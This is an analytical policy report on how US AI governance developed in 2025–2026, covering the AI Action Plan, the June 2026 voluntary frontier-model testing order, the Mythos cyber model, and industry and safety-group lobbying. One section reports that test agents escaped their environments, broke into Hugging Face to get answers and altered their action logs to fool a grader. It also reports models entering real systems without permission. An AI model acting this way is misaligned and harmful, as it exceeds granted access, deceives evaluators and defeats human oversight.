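The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions by federal agencies, most of them about removing rules, building data centres and power supplies, and selling American AI abroad. It also includes several measures that safety groups had wanted for years.

Under one section of the plan, the government is to invest in interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model, and control researchers look for ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Robustness is a model's ability to resist deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run the proposed programme with the Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Science Foundation. Under another section, the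 testing centre is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers.

The biosecurity section keeps Biden's approach to screening synthetic DNA but goes further, calling for enforcement rather than relying on suppliers' word.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan says |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for safety research | Future of Life Institute, in 2023 | Yes, on interpretability, control and robustness |
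| Government testing of frontier models for security risks | Anthropic and several safety groups | Yes, in partnership with developers |
| Screening of synthetic DNA | RAND, in 2023 | Yes, for institutions with federal research money |
| Mandatory outside audits of the most advanced models | Center for AI Policy | No |
| A ban on building systems that could escape human control, and compulsory off-switches | Future of Life Institute | No |
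| Regular bias audits | Leadership Conference | No; it removes diversity from NIST's risk framework |
| Continued work on voluntary risk standards | Center for Democracy & Technology | Yes, with that framework revised |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors | In part; agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding money |
| A centre for sharing information on AI security threats | True Ventures, an investor | Yes, at the Department of Homeland Security |

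The successful safety requests place very little burden on frontier developers. They fund research, have government staff test models, or put duties on laboratories that order DNA. The two requests that would have bound developers failed. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* shows the Center for Democracy & Technology asking for "voluntary" standards, which may have been a realistic judgment of what this administration would accept.

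This is what the capture theory predicts, since the big companies had little reason to object. Anthropic had asked for government testing in its submission, and said afterwards that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its proposals. But the pattern also fits the view that light regulation was a considered choice. The plan justifies interpretability research on the ground that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake, and an official could believe that without having heard of the Future of Life Institute.

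The plan's vocabulary suggests that someone in the White House knew the safety field. "AI control" was a fairly specialised research term in 2025, and few officials would have come up with it alone. But it may not have come from a comment. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the plan, had already written a good deal about frontier AI when he joined the White House in April, after the consultation had closed. Hiring him may have done more for interpretability than all the submissions that mentioned it.

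The plan includes an information-sharing centre, as True Ventures requested, but this match does not prove that the request influenced the plan. Carvão and colleagues present the centre as an idea that set venture capital firms apart. However, banks, hospitals and power companies have had similar centres for years, so officials could have borrowed the model from them.

The plan has no legal force, so an agency still has to act on each recommendation. The text also doesn't explain why officials preferred these requests to compulsory audits. The safety groups therefore reached the third of the five levels of response on testing, research and DNA screening, but stayed at the first on audits, where they had only submitted their views.

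### Who supplies the evidence

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described another way industry could win through comments, which Wagner calls "information capture". Companies and their lawyers send agencies so much technical material that officials come to see the problem as the companies do. Different groups do write about different topics. *DOCKET* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI tools that summarise comments, found that 63% of industry's comments on federal rules focused on economics and 67% of law firms' comments focused on legal questions. Unions wrote most about safety, at 39%, and individuals' comments were spread across all topics.

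Tran and colleagues tested part of this theory on AI. They searched for federal requests for comment and proposed rules closely related to AI, and kept the 40 that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. From these they took 2,664 comments of at least two pages and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. They compared commenters using a statistical model that adjusted for length, since longer comments usually cite more sources.

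| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil-society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Business | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources and a civil-society group about nine. Civil-society groups cited more of every type of source, including research articles, laws and government documents. Businesses relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their trade associations.

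This counts against the theory that industry overwhelms regulators with technical evidence, at least in writing, and it is awkward for companies that call for "evidence-based" policy. Tran and colleagues also describe civil-society groups as "honest brokers", experts who help officials see a wider range of options. The numbers support that description much less well, because a group can cite thirty papers that all reach the same conclusion. A company can also give an agency valuable evidence without citing anything, for example by explaining how it tests its own models.

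In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters produced 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil-society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade groups. If citing one's own research is a way of steering officials, nonprofits use it too.

The sample leaves out most of the people who wrote in. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 for being under two pages long. About 80% of those excluded comments came from individuals. They also removed copies of letters that thousands of people sent in mass campaigns, because earlier research found that such campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. These exclusions make sense in a study of citations, but they mean that the results describe organisations far better than they describe the public.

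In principle, comments with more evidence should have more influence. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, and nobody recorded what officials read or used. Many of the 40 consultations have not produced a regulation, so for those, researchers have no final rule to check for the evidence.

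## The June 2026 order on testing frontier models

Trump refused to sign a draft order on frontier models on 21 May 2026, then signed a revised version twelve days later. Both texts are public, so readers can compare them with outsiders' comments to check whose requests changed the order.

### Mythos and the banks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. The company had spent a few weeks using it to look for flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic, Mythos found thousands that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system.

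Mythos could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them, so a public release would have helped hackers break in before anyone had time to fix the software. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could start fixing the flaws, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing.

Banks had particular reason to worry because, in one test, Anthropic's security team compromised a web browser so that a hacker's site could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the country's largest banks at the Treasury and urged them to prepare, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials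 feared for the whole financial system and were not just continuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*.

Officials knew about the danger because Anthropic had told them. Notice & Comment reports that the company had already briefed senior officials and consulted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. No law required this. If Anthropic had kept its test results private, the government might not have learned what such models could do until after an attack.

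### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary draft

In late April the White House briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Under one plan, a working group of executives and officials would design an oversight system, possibly including a formal government review of new models.

Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, went further in public. On 6 May he said the White House was studying an order that would require developers to prove their models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Wiles replied on X the same day that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy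 to approve AI models, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

Officials may also have drafted a mandatory version. Citing unnamed sources, Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that they had considered a draft requiring companies to give the government early access to new models. The text of that draft has not leaked. Another idea, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, was to make review a condition of government contracts, which would have let a company refuse review by giving up federal business. Both ideas were gone by 20 May. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, compulsory sharing of models, like Hassett's idea of FDA-style licensing, met resistance from the technology industry and from other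 parts of the White House, so industry was not solely responsible for making the order voluntary.

Meanwhile, agencies were fighting over who would do the testing. The Office of the National Cyber Director wanted a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce Department officials objected that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies and that other countries would distrust the results.

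On 5 May the department's testing centre, then called CAISI, had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Days later its staff had to take the web page down, and nobody told them why. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure.

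The draft that emerged from all this was mild. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. Most of it told agencies to improve the government's own defences and set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials could coordinate the search for software flaws. The part on frontier models would have worked as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".
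2. Developers could ask whether a model qualified.
3. If it did, they could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

The 90 days in the draft ended when trusted partners got the model, although many news reports said they ended at public release. For a model like Mythos, those partners would be the companies trying to patch their software before hackers caught up. A developer that allowed the full 90 days could have kept these companies waiting for three months, so even someone who cares only about security had a reason to want a shorter review.

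### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on Thursday 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

Earlier that week, Kratsios, Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, had briefed Sacks on the draft. Sacks said he could accept it but wanted a shorter review, according to a Washington Post account carried by Mint. But he began raising objections late on Wednesday and called Trump on Thursday morning without telling White House staff.

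Sacks and officials disagreed on several points:

- He thought companies would feel obliged to wait for government clearance, whatever the order said.
- He feared that reviews would delay even small updates to existing models. Officials replied that the order covered only frontier models.
- He warned that a future administration could turn the scheme against companies. Officials replied that a future president wouldn't be bound by Trump's order anyway.

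The officials' last reply was correct, but it didn't fully answer Sacks, because a later president who wanted compulsory reviews could start much faster if the NSA already had a benchmark and staff to run it. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that on his podcast that month, Sacks had accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build "a permanent new infrastructure in Washington". But he accepted that the security concerns about Mythos were legitimate.

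It is less clear whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped to stop the order. The Washington Post reported that calls from both men and Sacks persuaded Trump not to sign. Musk called this false. He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterwards.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. That could fit the denials if Trump had decided before he talked to Musk and Zuckerberg. Both run companies that develop advanced models, so they had reason to play down their part, but officials who had lost the argument also had reason to blame billionaires. The evidence about Sacks is stronger, because he openly argued against government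 reviews and a senior White House official told Politico that he had derailed the order.

Trump may not have needed much persuading. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". According to Gizmodo, Politico also reported a more trivial explanation, that several chief executives couldn't come and planned to send deputies.

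### Who had access to the drafters

AI companies had access to the administration. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the cyber director's office was in "constant communication with frontier labs" and that any solution would combine their contributions. The draft also circulated among selected industry representatives before the planned signing, according to PPC Land (2026).

The companies took different positions. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the review from 90 days to 14.

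Safety groups worked mainly in public. On 18 May more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, sent him a letter asking him to require testing and government approval of dangerous models before release. They compared AI to nuclear technology and aviation, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The conservative group Humans First organised the letter, but the signatories also included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Dozens of pastors and local activists signed too. Safety groups had therefore found allies in Trump's own movement, which made it harder for officials to dismiss them as covert Democrats.

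In a Future of Life Institute poll published the day after the cancellation, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such powers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But a YouGov poll for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, cited by Mitchell, found similar support, with 82% of voters in favour of requiring early government access.

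It is not known whether any safety group saw a draft or met the people writing it. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, calls companies "the only external voices in the room". That claim goes further than the public evidence, because a private meeting with a nonprofit could easily have gone unreported. Even so, the White House praised the expertise of industry leaders while the order was being written, whereas the best-documented requests from safety groups were made through an open letter and a poll.

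Banks appear mainly as recipients of warnings and, in JPMorgan's case, early access to Mythos. It is also unknown whether they lobbied for the order. They may not have needed to, because Bessent was already making the case for protecting the financial system.

### The order Trump signed

After the cancellation, Wiles led a group of officials, including Bessent and Cairncross, who wanted to revive the order, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. One official told the magazine that ending the infighting would matter only "if it gets Trump to yes". Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported.

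The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost identical to the May draft. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the only two notable differences are that the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30 and that the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials who must be consulted. CyberScoop called the order significantly pared back and listed its bar on mandatory licensing among its main features, but the draft contained the same bar, word for word.

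| Who | What they wanted | What the signed order says |
|---|---|---|
| Some officials in early May | Compulsory early access, or reviews as a condition of government contracts | Developers choose whether to take part |
| Authors of the May draft | Up to 90 days of voluntary access | Up to 30 days |
| Several technology companies | 14 days | Up to 30 days |
| Sacks | A shorter review that could not become compulsory | Up to 30 days; the section does not authorise mandatory licensing |
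| Future of Life Institute | Power to block dangerous releases | No such power |
| Bannon and other conservative populists | Mandatory testing and government approval | Neither |
| National security officials | A leading role in evaluating models | The NSA decides which models qualify |
| Commerce Department | To keep its lead in testing | A consulting role |

The period fell from 90 days to 30, about four fifths of the cut wanted by the companies that asked for 14 days. The order says "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offered the government a single day would also be within its terms.

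According to CyberScoop, Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. He also said officials had agreed to review only models with a big jump in hacking ability. BGR's Sean Cooksey, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won on timing but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

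Cooksey is right about the text, but the shorter period could make a large difference in practice. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month stretch in which companies released six models. If all six had qualified for the full 90 days, the government would have been running about six reviews at a time, compared with about two under a 30-day limit. This is a reason to prefer the shorter period if the number of qualified testers stays the same.

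The bar on licensing is also narrow. It says that nothing in the section on frontier models shall be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress could still create such a requirement, and officials could still use powers from other laws, as they did ten days later with the export-control directive to Anthropic.

The scheme also covers only part of what safety groups want to test. The benchmark measures hacking, so neither the ability to help someone make a biological weapon nor skill at deceiving its developers would qualify a model. The results are classified, and agencies have not published the framework they wrote under the order. The order also has no provision for what happens if the government finds a model too dangerous to release.

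### Reactions

The leading developers praised the order. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic called it an important step, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, also called it a step in the right direction, but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government needed the power to block models that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

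Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of R Street feared that officials would use a nominally voluntary scheme to control other aspects of AI, including content (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the administration was redoing work it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year.

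The order may mainly have brought more agencies into existing testing, without changing what developers do. CSIS points out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with CAISI to test models for national security risks before public release. The order also did not end the rivalry among the agencies. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by 18 June the dispute between Bessent and Cairncross had deepened, and that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

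### Shock, industry pressure and an old idea

On the five levels of response, companies did much better than safety groups. They had access, the White House acknowledged their help, and officials adopted most of the cut in review time that some companies wanted. They did not need legal force because they wanted to avoid a legal duty.

There is no proof that safety groups had access to the administration, and the clearest acknowledgement of them was a dismissive remark about "doomers". The June 2026 order did adopt a weak form of their long-standing request for testing before release. The order, which was still in effect in December 2026, binds agencies but not developers, so it did not create the legal requirement on developers that the groups wanted. Their request for a power to block releases drew public attention but was not adopted.

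The arrival of Mythos best explains why the administration acted at all. Safety groups had asked for testing since 2023, but Trump's officials had spent 2025 removing requirements on developers. Within a month of Anthropic's announcement, some of the same officials were discussing a compulsory review. According to Mitchell, they were also worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks before the midterm elections.

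But officials reacted to more than capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI institute. Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, yet did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's public warning, its poor relations with the administration or the fact that Mythos came first may explain the difference.

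Industry pressure best explains the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Several companies and Sacks had asked for a shorter review, and its length was the main thing that changed after Sacks called Trump. CSIS suggests that 30 days was a compromise between security officials and those more sympathetic to industry. The cancellation also fits the capture theory's prediction that officials will soften a measure when developers object.

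The theory fits the rest of the episode less well. Two of the leading developers supported the draft that Trump cancelled, and he signed nearly all of it twelve days later. Because companies disagreed about the draft, following industry's wishes would not have settled whether to sign it. Trump's own dislike of regulation may have mattered as much as what the callers said.

Safety groups can reasonably claim the idea of testing models before release, but several other people could have brought it to the White House. Warner traced the order's provisions to Biden's 2023 order, bipartisan bills and three years of intelligence legislation. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the draft resembles a "kick the tires" period that Frazier had proposed with Dean Ball, who had drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan. Security officials had their own reasons to want an early look at a powerful hacking tool.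 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said it would be "insane" for the spy agencies not to have one, according to Görgen.

The details of the order point to those security officials. If safety groups had shaped it directly, it would probably include some of their other concerns, such as tests for biological weapons or loss of control, or published results. Neither the order nor the leaked draft includes any of these. The groups may even have made the draft easier to block, since its opponents could call it something that doomers wanted.

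## Appeals for binding rules in autumn 2026 and the White House's answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the June order was too weak. About a week after Trump signed it, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow. He wanted the government to require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI called for mandatory government testing the same month. If leading developers set federal policy, binding rules should have become much more likely once two of them asked for them.

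### Models that got out of their test environments

In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. Several AI agents worked in separate environments that were meant to be secure. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how the agents began to communicate through a shared software repository. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models, apparently to get some of the test answers. They then altered the records of their actions to fool the automatic grader. OpenAI's staff did not detect any of this at the time, according to The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026).

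OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had entered real computer systems without permission, as AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) reported. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring. A Meta system had also broken out of its test environment and reached the internet. In August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

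These incidents exposed a gap in the June order, which provides for reviews only shortly before a release. The model that attacked Hugging Face was still in internal testing, so a developer could take part in every voluntary review and still have the same accident.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon do most AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The number of signatories had reached 1,293 by the next day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

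In the letter, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools might include a way to check that a competitor had stopped a training run. The request was milder than the call for a slowdown that some news reports described. The employees argued that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so a way to slow down together must be ready before it is needed. A government could claim to have granted this request by opening talks with another country, so the request is a poor test of whether the White House took the letter into account.

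Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, supported the letter, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The companies were less united than their staff. Anthropic endorsed the letter, while OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

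### A resignation and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought no company could responsibly build an AI more capable than people unless governments intervened or the companies slowed down together. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

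Critics suspected a publicity campaign. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) pointed out that the Wall Street Journal's story appeared 18 minutes before Coxon's posts, and that Coxon had joined Anthropic at most four months earlier. The posts spread first through three people whose groups receive money from a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon probably had help with publicity, but that doesn't affect whether the warning was accurate. Hubinger and a colleague, Samuel Marks, also had little to gain by frightening the public just before their employer's stock-market listing. Marks wrote that more senior staff tend to be more worried, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

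The next day, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, published an essay calling for mandatory national safety regulation. Its title was "The AI Policy Window Is Open. We Need to Act," according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026) from Malone News, a newsletter hostile to such regulation. "Policy window" is Kingdon's term for a brief chance to change policy, and Lehane evidently meant to have a proposal ready.

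Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and laptops in their offices, and suggested METR for the job. He thought regulation would work better than voluntary promises because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. Within a day, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement for evaluators. Elon Musk echoed Amodei's call, according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026).

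There was reason to doubt the companies' commitment to their calls for binding rules. In February Anthropic had removed from its safety policy a promise to stop developing models if it could not control their risks. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. Anthropic makes the same argument for regulation, so the change could reflect either weak commitment or a sincere belief that one company can't solve the problem.

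### Sacks and the charge of capture

Sacks wasn't persuaded and told the companies to stop pretending they needed relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", Townhall reported. He also accused them of pretending that METR was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. He wrote that insisting on their own regulatory framework would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so Anthropic and OpenAI could break it by promising each other to slow down. Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate their talks, or at least to allow them. Sacks thought that any company worried about its own models could simply slow down. But a company that does so alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals that don't, which is the problem the employees had described. Anthropic later delayed the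 training of its next model by at least six weeks, so a company can slow down alone for a while, though it may not be able to do so for a year.

The complaint about METR has some basis. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but they are a good reason for the government, rather than the companies, to choose the evaluators. That would require the kind of official oversight that Sacks opposes.

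If Sacks is right, Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly attempting regulatory capture, with help from their employees and several nonprofits, but the attempt failed, at least in the White House.

### An unpublished testing framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to write the framework for voluntary testing, and they finished on time. On 4 August they briefed the industry on it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not publish the document, say how it would measure models or announce when testing would start.

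The largest developers learned the details only after officials had finished, which is some evidence against the capture theory. However, Semafor expected the framework to resemble the tests that companies had already agreed to, so they may have had little to object to.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and R Street on the right. They included at least one safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI. The letter made three main arguments:

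- Officials who see a model first may be able to restrict everyone else's access to it, so the public should know how they decide.
- If only the largest companies know the rules, smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage, which could lead to regulatory capture.
- Congress needs to see the framework in order to write a law on the same subject.

The groups accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret for reasons of national security.

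The request was modest, because publishing the framework would have imposed no duty on developers. The usual objections about cost, start-ups and delay therefore did not apply. The signers included both R Street, which opposes most new AI regulation, and Public Citizen, which wants much more. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the document a day later, and it apparently remained unpublished in early December. There is no public sign that the White House replied to the groups. Officials may have had security reasons for keeping the tests secret, but these would not explain why they withheld the whole text.

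### A draft order that stalled

Some officials had a more ambitious plan, a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create one over the summer, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Industry members usually fund and run such a body under government supervision. FINRA, the usual American example, writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

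Sacks attacked the idea in August, in remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes. He said the body would test and approve models before release and report to the government, so calling it "self-regulating" was a "total fig leaf". He named Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as the people behind it, and predicted it would become "pure regulatory capture".

Sacks had a point about the label, since a body with government backing to hold back a product is a regulator, whoever pays its staff. If he was also right about who supported it, two of the most powerful people in the industry wanted a regulator and didn't get one. Sacks had helped to stop the order in May, but it is not known whether he stopped this one.

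By late September, Trump was saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Four days after the article appeared, Trump signed an accord on AI safety.

### The accord of 29 September

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the accord to a conversation at a state dinner for Xi the week before, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who helped gather support, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch at the White House. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reported that Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and that two of them said Huang and administration officials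 had helped shape the text.

The companies that signed promised four layers of checks, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models don't break into other systems unintentionally.
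2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees the controls and receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

The promise about unintended hacking looks like a response to the summer's incidents. The outside auditors resemble those that Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier and the Future of Life Institute in 2023, but the accord does not legally require them. Business Standard notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or testing method. The text also sets no timetable.

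Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the lunch but did not sign, and neither did Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Their reasons are unclear. Microsoft and Amazon had joined more than 100 other companies in late August in an open letter calling for collective action to prepare for superintelligence, so they weren't opposed to every joint statement on the subject.

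The people known to have shaped the accord were all company executives or public officials, and the published accounts mention no independent group. A nonprofit could have quietly advised one of the companies, but there was little time for consultation between the dinner and the lunch. By comparison, a request for information usually gives the public at least a few weeks to reply.

Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but gave no details of its powers. When reporters asked him why the rules weren't tougher, he replied that the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

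### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

The accord left the government's testing centre without a clear role. Its position had been weakening since June, when the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out Trump's order. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's power, according to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

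In October, the White House prepared to take charge of three senior officials from the centre, now called CAISSI. A White House official said the move was meant to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The three were to report to Cairncross and to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to CNA. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, so this may have been an agreed merger rather than a takeover.

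On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who did not want to be named, reported that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that political appointees could change or suppress test results to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science and technology advisers.

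Critics and supporters could both be right, since an office can gain influence and lose independence at the same time. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone has altered the centre's results as long as it publishes none of them.

Companies are spending far more on evaluation than the government. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISSI's annual budget. But a company can limit what its evaluator sees and end the contract.

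### Amodei's five principles

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and many of their leaders wanted legislation on AI. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what he thought a law should contain. His five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier, appear in detail in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

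| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company starts training a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, and publication of serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or by auditors it has approved, with power to block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Independent evaluators | Access to the company similar to an employee's |
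| Waiting period | About 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, which officials could extend |
| Safety standards | Stricter standards for more capable models, with power to stop companies that don't meet them |

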